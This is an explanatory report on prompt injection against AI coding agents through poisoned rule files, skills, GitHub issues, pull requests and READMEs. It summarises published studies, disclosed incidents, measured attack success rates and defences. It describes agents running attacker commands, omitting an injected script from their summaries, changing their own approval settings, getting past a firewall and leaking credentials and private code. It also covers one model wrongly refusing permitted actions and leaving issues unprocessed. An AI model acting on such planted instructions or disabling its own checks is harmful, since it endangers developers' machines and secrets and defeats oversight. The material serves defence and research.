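Rule files and skills consist of instructions that the model is supposed to follow, so an attacker who controls one doesn't need to make data look like a command. An instruction inside a tool description, by contrast, is at least a little out of place, because the description is meant to describe the tool.

A rule file sits in a project's repository, so everyone who clones or forks the project gets a copy. An agentic editor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, loads the file automatically when someone works on the project. Developers also copy rule files from strangers. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that one public collection of rules for the editor Cursor had more than 33,000 stars on GitHub.

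Public discussion of the risk began on 18 March 2025, when the company Pillar Security disclosed what it called the Rules File Backdoor. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes the demonstration. Pillar's researchers prepared a rule file that looked like harmless advice on writing web pages but also held an instruction in characters that editors don't display. When they asked Cursor for a simple web page, the agent added a script loaded from an attacker-controlled site and left the script out of its summary. The same attack worked in GitHub Copilot. Once a project accepts such a file, the file affects every later session of every team member, and it often survives when someone forks the project.

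Neither vendor accepted it as a flaw in its product. Cursor replied that the risk was the user's responsibility and kept to that view after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub replied that users are responsible for reviewing the suggestions they accept. That position is reasonable when the reviewer can see the problem, as with the script added to the generated page. But Karliner reports that the hidden instruction did not show up on GitHub's pull request page either, so a careful maintainer could have approved the rule file. On 1 May 2025, GitHub began displaying a warning on files that contain hidden text. The warning doesn't help with visible instructions, which reviewers can still miss in a long file.

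### From insecure code to shell commands

Pillar's demonstration made the assistant write bad code, but Pillar reported no success rate. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues measured how often a poisoned rule file makes an agent run commands on the developer's machine. Their test system, AIShellJack, opens an editor with a real project and a poisoned rule file, then enters an ordinary request to refactor the code according to the rules. It waits up to three minutes and records every command the agent runs.

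The researchers wrote 314 payloads, each asking for one action in plain language. The actions came from a public library of security tests and covered 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do once they reach a system. The researchers took five rule files from a popular collection of Cursor rules and paired them with five open-source projects in languages such as TypeScript, Python and C++. They tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102.

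Both editors ran with automatic approval, so no command needed the user's consent. Liu and colleagues justify this setting by noting that many developers use it. The results therefore don't show what would happen to a developer who reads every approval prompt.

AIShellJack compares the commands the agent ran with those the payload called for. It counts an attack as successful if at least a fifth of the expected elements match, or if any match goes beyond routine setup such as creating a folder. This rule is lenient, but two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that AIShellJack had classified 99.1 per cent of them correctly. In 89.6 per cent of the successful attacks, the agent had carried out the whole action.

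In Cursor's Auto mode, where the editor picks the model, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9 to 84.1 per cent across the five projects. The next table gives averages over those projects for each kind of goal. The payload counts add up to more than 314 because the catalogue lists some techniques under several goals.

| Attacker's goal | Payloads | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into a system | 3 | 93.3% |
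| Exploring the machine and its files | 56 | 91.1% |
| Destroying or disrupting data and services | 20 | 83.0% |
| Communicating with an outside controller | 17 | 80.0% |
| Gathering data | 20 | 77.0% |
| Running malicious code | 30 | 75.3% |
| Gaining higher permissions | 38 | 71.5% |
| Stealing passwords and keys | 39 | 68.2% |
| Avoiding detection | 113 | 67.6% |
| Keeping access for later | 37 | 62.7% |
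| Sending data out | 9 | 55.6% |

The top and bottom rows are based on very few payloads. Exploration probably has a high success rate because it uses the same commands as normal development, such as listing files and reading settings. Yet more conspicuous actions, such as creating user accounts or changing system services, also succeeded more than half the time. Most payloads described only the intended result, and the agent worked out the commands.

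### How much the editor matters

Liu and colleagues ran all 314 payloads on the TypeScript project with different editors and models.

| Editor and model | Attack succeeded | Agent ran only harmless commands | Agent ran no command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto mode | 83.4% | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 8.0% | 24.8% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% | 21.3% | 26.8% |
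| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 44.9% | 11.5% |

(The paper's text gives 76.8 per cent for Cursor with Gemini, but the outcomes for that setting add up to 100 only with the lower figure. The outcomes for Cursor with Claude add up to almost 104, so at least one of those numbers is also wrong.)

Copilot was less vulnerable than Cursor with either model, by 17 percentage points with Claude and more than 30 with Gemini. Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot. A model's result in one editor is therefore a poor guide to its result in another, since each editor adds its own instructions and tools. The researchers could not say what made the difference, because both vendors keep much of that material private and the agents' reasoning wasn't visible.

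A further test on a sample of 20 payloads varied the user's request and the wording around the payload. Changing the request hardly mattered. Between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded whether or not the request mentioned the rules, and even when the task was only to rewrite the README. The wording around the payload mattered far more, with successes ranging from 0 to 19 across five versions. The headline rate of 84 per cent therefore reflects one effective wording and doesn't show that agents follow any command they find in a rule file. The failed versions don't make agents safe, however, because an attacker can try several wordings.

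Removing the agent's access to the terminal would not have solved the problem. In a further 314 tests on one Python project, the payload contained an instruction to put the command into the program's own code. In 277 of them (88.2 per cent), the resulting file contained the malicious code. That code can run the next time the developer runs the program, and no approval prompt covers that step.

Liu and colleagues ran each test only once. The editors and models date from mid-2025, so the rates may not hold for current versions.

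### An agent that can change its own permissions

AIShellJack assumed that the developer had already turned approval off. In the summer of 2025, a flaw in GitHub Copilot let an attacker make the agent turn it off. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a blog post by one of the people who found the flaw, explains how two reasonable design choices together caused it. Copilot's agent could create and change project files without asking, and it saved its edits to disk at once. The project folder also held the setting that controlled whether Copilot had to ask before running commands. Injected text from a source file, web page or issue could lead the agent to change that setting, after which it could run commands without confirmation.

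An approval prompt protects the user only if the agent can't remove it. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't be able to edit any file that grants it power, including the list of external servers it may start and the tasks an editor runs automatically. Embrace The Red points out that developers often use several agents in one project, so one agent could also loosen another's settings.

The finder reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and at least two other researchers discovered it independently. Microsoft was already tracking the problem and fixed it in August. Microsoft's official record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists it as CVE-2025-53773 with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. The record describes a command injection and doesn't mention approval settings. It names only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, with version 17.14.12 as the fix, although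 the public demonstration used VS Code. Someone reading only this record would have had trouble recognising the underlying design error.

VS Code has since stopped its agent from editing files outside the open project, according to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, published in August 2025. That change alone would not have prevented the attack, because the setting was inside the project. A second change addressed the attack directly by requiring the user to confirm edits to sensitive files, such as configuration files, but at the time it was available only in the preview version.

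Microsoft's current security guidance for VS Code includes this confirmation for sensitive edits, along with several permission levels and a sandbox for commands. The confirmation covers only supported edits, so a terminal command may still change the same file, and the modes that approve everything automatically can skip the check. The sandbox allows outbound network connections by default. For unfamiliar projects, Microsoft recommends Restricted Mode until the user has inspected any configuration that can run code. It also warns that instructions to the model "aren't an enforcement boundary", so a rule forbidding the agent to change its settings can't replace locking them.

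These changes mainly help developers who leave approval switched on. Developers can still choose the configuration that AIShellJack tested in VS Code, in which the agent runs commands without asking.

### Skills and the problem of instructions among instructions

A skill is riskier than a rule file in one respect, because it can include scripts as well as text. Its instructions may also fill many pages with steps for handling a file format or calling an outside service.

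Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) argue in *SKILL-INJECT* that many standard defences against prompt injection are a poor fit for skills. Those defences try to keep the model from following instructions in text that should be data, but a skill legitimately consists of instructions. The agent therefore has to tell a bad instruction from good ones in the same file, often for a system it otherwise knows nothing about.

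Their benchmark, published in February 2026, uses 23 skills for work such as document editing, machine learning, payments and healthcare. The researchers wrote 30 plainly harmful injections, which no agent should carry out, including ones that delete the user's files or encrypt them as ransomware does. Another 41 are context-dependent, meaning the same instruction may be right in one organisation and a breach in another. Pairing the injections with ordinary user tasks gives 202 cases, of which 76 are plainly harmful and 126 are context-dependent.

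The researchers ran the cases in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, each with its vendor's own models. A separate model judged from the agent's output, files and command history whether the agent had finished the user's task and whether it had carried out the injection. For the context-dependent cases, they repeated the test with a policy in the agent's instructions that expressly permitted the action, and again with one that expressly forbade it.

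| Model | Plainly harmful | Context-dependent, no policy | Context-dependent, permitted | Context-dependent, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | not given | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
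| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not given | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not given | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% |

Agents carried out plainly harmful injections in 8.5 to 68.3 per cent of cases. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate despite being the smallest Anthropic model in the test, so size and general ability don't explain the spread. With no policy, it also completed only 65 per cent of users' ordinary tasks, compared with 96 per cent for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so some of its apparent safety may come from carrying out fewer of any skill's instructions.

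The paper's figures are inconsistent. Its text gives rates of 41.0 to 79.0 per cent for context-dependent injections without a policy, but its detailed results, used above, range from 8.6 to 67.6 per cent. Those results also cover 139 context-dependent and 82 plainly harmful cases, while the benchmark description lists 126 and 76. The large differences between models are probably real, but small ones shouldn't carry much weight.

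Single runs also understate the danger from an attacker who tries more than once. Schmotz and colleagues placed each of 36 plainly harmful injections at five positions in the skill file. At least one attempt succeeded for 61.1 per cent of the injections with GPT-5.2-Codex and 19.4 per cent with Opus 4.5. Injections also worked more often when the harmful part was in an accompanying script. For context-dependent injections, the success rate was 71.8 per cent with a script and 53.8 per cent with text alone. The agents often ran the script without reading it, so anyone reviewing a skill needs to read its scripts too.

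### Why context makes an instruction hard to judge

One of the test skills helps with presentations and includes a step that backs up each edited file to a central server. This is good practice if the user's company owns the server, but if a stranger owns it, the step steals every presentation the agent edits. The two cases differ only in who owns the server and what the company's rules allow. The skill file can't establish either, and it contains no suspicious wording for a filter to detect.

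For the same reason, the figures without a policy are hard to interpret. Schmotz and colleagues acknowledge that following an ambiguous step is not clearly a failure, because an agent that refused all such steps would be of little use. Following a step is unambiguously a security failure only when a policy forbids it, and refusing a step that the policy permits is a failure to do authorised work.

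Comparing an agent's behaviour under the two policies tests its judgement better than any single rate. An ideal agent would always carry out the permitted action and never the forbidden one, a difference of 100 percentage points. The largest difference was about 30 points, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Telling the agents that an action was forbidden lowered the rate for ten of the eleven models, but the rate rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three models still carried out the forbidden action in more than 45 per cent of cases.

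Opus 4.5 made the opposite mistake. It carried out the permitted action less often than the forbidden one, and in its explanations it described the permission as part of an attack. This suspicion was wrong in the experiment but understandable, because the agent received the permission as text, and an attacker would also write text authorising a questionable step. An agent would need a way to check authorisation that does not depend on how convincing the text sounds.

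Asking a model to screen skills before installation had the same problem. Opus 4.5 recommended 97.1 per cent of the clean skills and only 4.4 per cent of the injected ones, but it recommended none of the injected skills when a policy permitted the action. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini recommended 67.6 per cent of the skills with a permitted action, but it also recommended 35.3 per cent of the injected skills when it had no policy.

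### What later studies of skills found

Known malicious skills are fairly rare. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of public registries that confirmed 157 of 98,380 skills as malicious, or about one in 630. Many of those in circulation may also be ineffective. For *SkillJect*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected malicious skills from public sources and ran them in four agents, which refused or ignored most of the harmful instructions.

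More sophisticated attacks succeeded far more often. Jia and colleagues found that harmful commands stated outright in a skill never succeeded in Claude Code with any of four models, while skills produced by their automated method succeeded in 80.7 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 47.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.2 per cent with GLM-4.7. On a smaller sample with newer models, the rate was 28.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 29.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, but above 90 per cent for three others. With the same skills and harmful scripts as *SKILL-INJECT*, the automated method raised the average success rate from 32.3 to 69.1 per cent. Tests that use a fixed set of handwritten injections can therefore greatly understate how often an attacker who adapts would succeed.

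In August 2026, Yang and colleagues reported success rates of 95.5 to 96.1 per cent for Gemini CLI and 71.6 to 74.0 per cent for Qwen Code, an open-source agent from Alibaba. They tested 2,826 malicious skills on each agent with automatic approval switched on. They counted a success when the agent declared that it would run the harmful command, so the rates are best read as a measure of how readily the agents agreed, and they are not comparable with those of AIShellJack. They could confirm that the command ran in only one of 5,629 completed runs. They blame the two-minute time limit and the restrictive test environment, although they also report that two minutes was enough in preliminary runs for an agent to run the command or decline it.

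The Qwen figure also depends on the judge. Three models judged each transcript, and their individual verdicts would put the rate at 22.4, 72.3 and 94.8 per cent. A person who labelled a sample without seeing those verdicts estimated 70.9 per cent, close to the majority vote. Much of the disagreement arose because Qwen Code often mentioned the planted step and then moved on to the user's task without indicating whether it would comply.

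As with poisoned tool descriptions, the agents rarely recognised an attack outright, and they explicitly refused a harmful step as unsafe in only 1.99 per cent of all runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the step or never committed to it. Qwen Code sometimes declined a step because it had nothing to do with the web app the user wanted. This accounted for a tenth of the failed attacks on it and never occurred with Gemini CLI. The two agents differed most on commands that sent data out of the machine, where attacks succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time against Qwen Code and 95.5 per cent against Gemini CLI.

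## How is text hidden in issues, pull requests and READMEs, and how often?

A malicious rule file or skill usually affects an agent only after someone accepts it into a project or installs it. Outsiders can post issues, comments and pull requests (proposed changes to a project) without that approval. Some projects run agents that read these posts as soon as they arrive, to label issues, look for duplicates or review code. Maintainers read the same posts, so an attacker may want to include text that the agent reads but the maintainers don't see.

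### What the page leaves out

GitHub stores issues, pull requests, comments and READMEs as Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. When GitHub converts the Markdown into the page that people see, it leaves out some of the text. Most agents receive the raw Markdown, so an agent can read text in an issue that a maintainer doesn't see on the page.

Nakibly and Babo searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred GitHub repositories for text hidden in any of four ways. About 5 per cent contained hidden text, nearly all of it harmless.

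| Technique | How it hides text | READMEs that use it | READMEs that use it to address AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | GitHub never displays them | 88,983 | 105 |
| CSS hiding | Styling makes the text invisible or gives it zero size | 14,275 | 1 |
| Invisible Unicode | The characters have no visible shape, or change the order in which others appear | 1,777 | 1 |
| White LaTeX | A formula appears in the page's background colour | 29 | 0 |

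HTML comments work everywhere and need no special characters. They attract little suspicion because projects also use them for legitimate purposes, such as guidance in templates. Whether CSS hides text depends on where people read the file. GitHub's site strips the styling, but package registries, documentation sites and editor previews may apply it.

Many demonstrations, including Pillar's attack through rule files, use invisible Unicode characters, but Nakibly and Babo found little misuse of them. They decoded all 1,797 passages by hand, and almost all were legitimate, such as parts of emoji and flags or the character that keeps neighbouring letters from joining in Persian and Arabic. Some were demonstrations in repositories about security testing. Only one passage instructed agents reading the README, and it asked them to praise a particular contributor's work. A filter that deleted every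 invisible character would therefore mostly damage legitimate text.

### Attacks that researchers have demonstrated

Many of the exposed agents run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, which starts a workflow when something happens in a repository. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines 1,033 AI-assisted components for this service and describes two ways untrusted text can cause harm. It can reach the agent's prompt and make the agent misuse its tools, or it can influence the agent's output, which a later script may then act on. Removing an agent's dangerous tools therefore doesn't make it safe if a script acts on its output without checking it.

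In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, a set of attacks he developed with Johns Hopkins University researchers against three agents. The details below come from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Agent | Where the payload sat | Consequence | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Credentials appeared in the review's findings or the log | $100 | Blocked one command |
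| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | The agent revealed its full API key | $1,337 | Added warnings to the system prompt |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | HTML comment in an issue | The agent searched for secrets and got past the network firewall | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation |

Only the attack on Copilot used hidden text. Copilot started only after a developer assigned it the issue, and the developer would probably have looked at the issue first. The other two agents started automatically, so the attacker didn't need to hide the payload from a person.

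The fixes were narrow. Anthropic blocked one command but did not limit the agent to the tools that a security review needs. Guan expected the attack to work again with a different payload, though he did not attempt a full bypass. Google added warnings but left the agent's tools unchanged.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic received Guan's findings in October 2025, rated them 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid him in November. GitHub first said it could not reproduce the problem. None of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that security scanners use to recognise a flaw. Users who had pinned an older version had no easy way to learn they were exposed.

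**GitLost**, which the security company Noma published in July 2026, needed no hidden text. It targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets teams describe automation in ordinary language and runs an agent to carry it out. Levi reports in *GitLost* that the vulnerable workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones, and could post a comment in reply. Noma's issue looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent answered it by publicly posting a private repository's README. Noma got past GitHub's safeguards against this by trying variations and adding a single word.

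InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) lists Noma's recommendations, which include giving agents only the access they need, limiting what they can publish and isolating users' text from instructions. Limiting access is the most dependable of these, because an agent that can't read a private repository can't leak it, whatever instructions the issue contains.

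Reports disagree about whether GitHub fixed the flaw. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that there was no code fix and that GitHub had not added a documentation warning proposed by Noma. Cross (2026) wrote in late August, in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub*, that GitHub had patched the flaw, but did not describe the patch.

When the product entered public preview in June, it already had read-only permissions by default, a sandbox behind a firewall and a separate job that scans proposed changes (GitHub, 2026). Read-only permissions could not have stopped GitLost, since the agent needed only to read a private file and the workflow allowed it to reply. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reported that GitHub made the product generally available on 28 October. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available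 with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections do not cover custom jobs or workflows with direct write permissions, so a project's safety still depends on how it configures each workflow.

**Agentjacking** exploits a similar weakness outside GitHub. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how Tenet Security submitted false error reports to Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from software. The key for submitting errors is public by design, because web applications have to send reports from their users' browsers. When a developer asks an agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent fetches the false report along with the real ones and may mistake its text for Sentry's own repair advice. Tenet reported an 85 per cent success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and found 2,388 organisations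 with keys that an attacker could use. The second figure counts exposed organisations, not victims. Tenet specialises in securing agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

### When a pull request supplies the rules for its own review

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) compared different places to hide an attack's text in live GitHub workflows, which attack demonstrations seldom do. For each trial, the researchers' software created a temporary repository, submitted a malicious contribution and checked what happened. They tried eleven attacks, five times each, on workflows for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline. The workflows started without a maintainer's approval.

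Payloads in the text of an issue or pull request mostly failed. In the main comparison, none worked on the three Claude models, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older GPT-4o-mini followed both payloads it received, and two smaller Gemini models each followed one of the four they received.

Rule files worked far better. To review a pull request, a workflow copies the proposed version of the project onto the machine where the agent runs. If the pull request adds a rule file, the harness loads it as the project's own instructions before the agent examines the change. Projects normally control their rule files by deciding which changes to accept, but this file takes effect before anyone has accepted it. Both attacks that used this route succeeded on seven of nine models, all except Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

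One of these attacks needed no commands or stolen credentials. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw and a rule file that put that kind of flaw outside the scope of the review. Claude didn't report the flaw, but it did when the researchers left out the rule file. Tool restrictions can't prevent this, because the harm is a missing warning.

The difference between the two carriers varied by platform. On GitLab, as on GitHub, two attacks on Claude Code worked in all five runs through a rule file and in none through the pull request's text. On Hugging Face, which hosts models and code, the rule file also worked every time, but attacks through the pull request's text stole a token in all five runs and changed the review's verdict in one. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives both kinds of text the same authority, but they did not inspect the agent.

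They also checked whether simulated tests would have predicted the live results. Of 69 ways to attack the workflows, 14 worked in reality. The AgentDojo benchmark identified four of those 14, while the InjecAgent and ToolEmu benchmarks identified none. Some of the real attacks depended on finding credentials that earlier steps had left on disk, and the simulations had no such credentials.

Five failed runs don't establish that an attack never works, because the researchers calculate that its success rate could still be as high as 43 per cent per attempt. They also changed the trigger of Google's workflow so that outsiders' pull requests could run with access to the repository's secrets, which made one of the thefts possible. Many repositories could still be exposed. A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, though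 it did not show how many used the configuration tested.

### Plain instructions in READMEs

An attacker may not need to hide anything in a README, because readers expect it to contain commands. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, ReadSecBench, from 500 real README files. They added visible instructions to send private files to an outsider, written to look like ordinary setup steps. The instructions varied in phrasing, specificity and whether they appeared in the README or in a linked file.

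A commercial agent with control of a computer sent out the files in up to 85 per cent of trials. Results were similar across projects in five programming languages and three positions in the file. The agent also followed links to instructions stored elsewhere. Models from four families also complied in a simulated environment.

None of the 15 people in an accompanying study noticed the planted instructions. With so few participants, the true share who would notice could be as high as about one in five. Kao and colleagues also tested 12 detectors based on fixed rules and six based on language models, and none was reliable without raising too many false alarms. Legitimate setup guides also tell the reader to download files, run scripts and contact servers, so detectors have little basis for telling them apart from malicious ones. Showing a reviewer the raw Markdown would expose an HTML comment,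 but it would not make these payloads easier to spot.

### Searching GitHub for hidden instructions

These experiments don't measure how often people attempt such attacks. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo of the security company Radware published the first large count for GitHub. They collected every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, about 95 million. They added roughly 47.6 million older posts and comments, going back to August 2025, from GH Archive, a partial public record of GitHub activity.

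Nakibly and Babo first searched one month of posts for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false alarms. Of the false alarms, 53 were ordinary English, 29 were security reports that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of filters. Keyword search on GitHub mostly finds people discussing prompt injection, and it misses attacks that use other words or languages. The researchers therefore searched for concealed text instead, whatever it said.

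| Step | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text, after removal of known software markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast language model as possibly aimed at an AI agent | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Left after removal of template text | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by people | 2,281 |

The researchers compared the hidden text in each post with every version of the project's templates since August 2025. This check removed 7,890 posts, or 60 per cent of those that the stronger model had kept. Many projects give contributors a template for new issues and pull requests, with guidance in HTML comments. GitHub copies the whole template into each new post, including the comments, so a detector wrongly attributes the project's hidden text to the contributor. If a template included a hidden request for AI agents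 to identify themselves, every pull request made with it would add a false finding.

The models labelled 1,019 of the remaining posts as attacks, but human reviewers confirmed only 32 of them and found another 11 that the models had labelled as something else. The models' labels alone would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold.

That left 43 hidden attacks on someone else's agent among 142,716,078 posts, or roughly one in 3.3 million.

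### Most hidden messages come from the projects themselves

| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent marks an issue as taken so that others skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request for code reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | A notice that only a human may fill in part of a form |
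| Attacks | 43 | 2% | An instruction to reveal credentials |

Agents on some projects have started to claim tasks, hand over work and record their progress in hidden comments, which keeps the page uncluttered for human readers. Owners, members and other insiders wrote 94 per cent of these comments. The practice grew from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026, while attacks showed no clear trend. Five projects accounted for 56 per cent of the comments.

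Anyone who can comment can type the same markers. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. A forged copy could do damage if the agent or script that reads it doesn't verify who posted it. The researchers did not examine the projects' code for this verification, and they saw no attack that copied a real marker. But one attacker made up a note to an issue-sorting agent at Microsoft, saying that someone had already reviewed the issue.

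Some well-intentioned uses of hidden text also cause problems. In one pull request to a library related to the data tool pandas, a hidden comment gave the AI agent a full plan for the work and labelled it as invisible to human reviewers. The agent was therefore following instructions that the reviewers didn't see.

### Who the attackers aimed at

Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets such as access tokens, 16 tried to use the agent for the attacker's own purposes, and eight tried to falsify the agent's verdict, for instance by getting a triage agent, which sorts and labels new issues, to approve an issue. Eleven of the 16 were copies of one issue that a single account posted in its own repositories, with a request that any agent working on it promote those repositories. Counting the copies as one leaves 33 distinct attacks.

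Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project ran, most often a triage agent, and 19 targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which suggests the attacker had read the project's workflow first. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that a payload ran, and half of the accounts that still existed had been at least 2.8 years old at the time. Nakibly and Babo counted these six as attacks because the same services can receive real secrets.

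Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues, four were in pull requests, and none were in comments. In most of them, the hidden text followed a plausible bug report, so a maintainer would see nothing odd. On 10 November 2026, 34 were still online with the hidden text intact, and only one of the attacked projects had deleted the post. Agents can still read an issue's text after it is closed.

READMEs contained very few hidden attacks. Of the two million popular repositories, 107 had hidden text for AI agents in their README, and four of those contained attacks, using two payloads between them. One payload told agents to buy a digital token, and the other told them to run a long download and training process without asking the user. A check of 250,000 newly created repositories found none. This fits the difference in authorship, since an attacker must usually control the project or get a change accepted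 to put text in its README.

The figure of one attack in 3.3 million posts is a minimum, because the count includes only text that a person can't see. It would have missed the titles in Comment and Control, the polite request in GitLost and every payload in ReadSecBench. It also excluded commit messages, source code and rule files. Comments are badly underrepresented, since GH Archive held only about 2 per cent of GitHub's issue volume by August 2026.

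The search of issues, pull requests and comments also covered only HTML comments. Nakibly and Babo argue that this misses few cases, because HTML comments held 105 of the 107 README findings. But most README authors were giving harmless instructions and had no filter to evade, so their habits are weak evidence of how attackers hide text in issues.

### Would the attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. They gave each model the issue or pull request, a short prompt suited to the kind of agent under attack, and mock tools that recorded its requests without carrying them out. They then repeated the test with HTML comments removed, for a total of 430 runs with one response each.

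| Model | Attacks followed | No answer at all | Injection pointed out | No answer with comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed any of the attacks. It carried out seven fully and one partly, or 19 per cent of the total. It followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. A forged verdict may look more like part of the job, because triage agents normally apply labels. The 19 per cent rate is more worrying because projects have good reason to choose cheap, fast models for an agent that runs on every new issue.

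Claude Opus 5.5, one of the safest models, gave no answer in 22 of the 43 runs. The attack failed in those runs, but the issue also went unprocessed, which could help an attacker who only wanted to disrupt a project's triage. GPT-5.6 Terra never followed an attack and always gave an answer.

No model followed an attack once the researchers had removed the HTML comments. This was almost inevitable, because every payload was in an HTML comment and the researchers didn't count an action as compliance if the same model performed it without the hidden text. The result confirms that the visible part of the issue didn't cause the behaviour, but it doesn't show how well removing comments would work against attackers who knew about it and wrote their payloads in visible text.

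The replay may also understate or overstate the danger in real projects. It used current models, while a deployed agent may run an older one. It scored multi-step attacks only on their first step, and real workflows may have weaker or stronger protections than the prompts in the test.

### Removing text by format or by author

A platform can strip all HTML comments before its agent reads a post, and Nakibly and Babo found one that does. But 2,238 of their 2,281 findings (98 per cent) were not attacks, and stripping every comment would also delete the messages that projects' agents leave for one another, the notices that restrict contributors' agents and the settings for AI reviewers.

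They recommend filtering by author instead, removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping hidden text written by the project's members and bots. The filter also has to recognise the project's templates, since an outsider's post may include hidden text from them.

GitHub Agentic Workflows has a stricter form of this called integrity filtering. According to GitHub's documentation, it checks the author's relationship to the project and whether the content has been merged into the main branch. The filter withholds items below the project's chosen trust level from the model and logs each removal. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives a collaborator's review comment as an example of approved content. Because the filter removes the whole item, it also works against visible payloads. However, it prevents an agent from sorting strangers' bug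 reports when it withholds them.

Isbarov and colleagues measured this trade-off in their live workflows, using five ordinary reviews and nine attacks that arrived through pull requests.

| Countermeasure | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Stop leaving the access token on disk | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including rule files | 4 | 3 |
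| The three measures above together | 4 | 2 |
| Ignore authors outside a trusted list | 4 | 0 |
| All four measures together | 3 | 0 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 | 9 |

Keeping the access token off the disk had no drawbacks, so every project can adopt it. Preventing the agent from merging code didn't stop any attack from reaching its original goal, because a misled reviewer still gives the maintainers false reassurance. The author filter was the only measure that stopped all nine attacks on its own, but all nine came from outsiders. It would not have stopped a malicious rule file that the project had already merged.

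An account can also post text that someone else wrote. In one of the 43 attacks, a small game's chat bot turned its users' feature requests into GitHub issues for a coding agent to implement. A user asked for a new command with a secret advantage built in, and the bot filed the request. A filter that trusted the project's own bot would have let the request through. A project that passes outside text to its agents through a bot therefore needs to record where the text came from as well as which account posted it.

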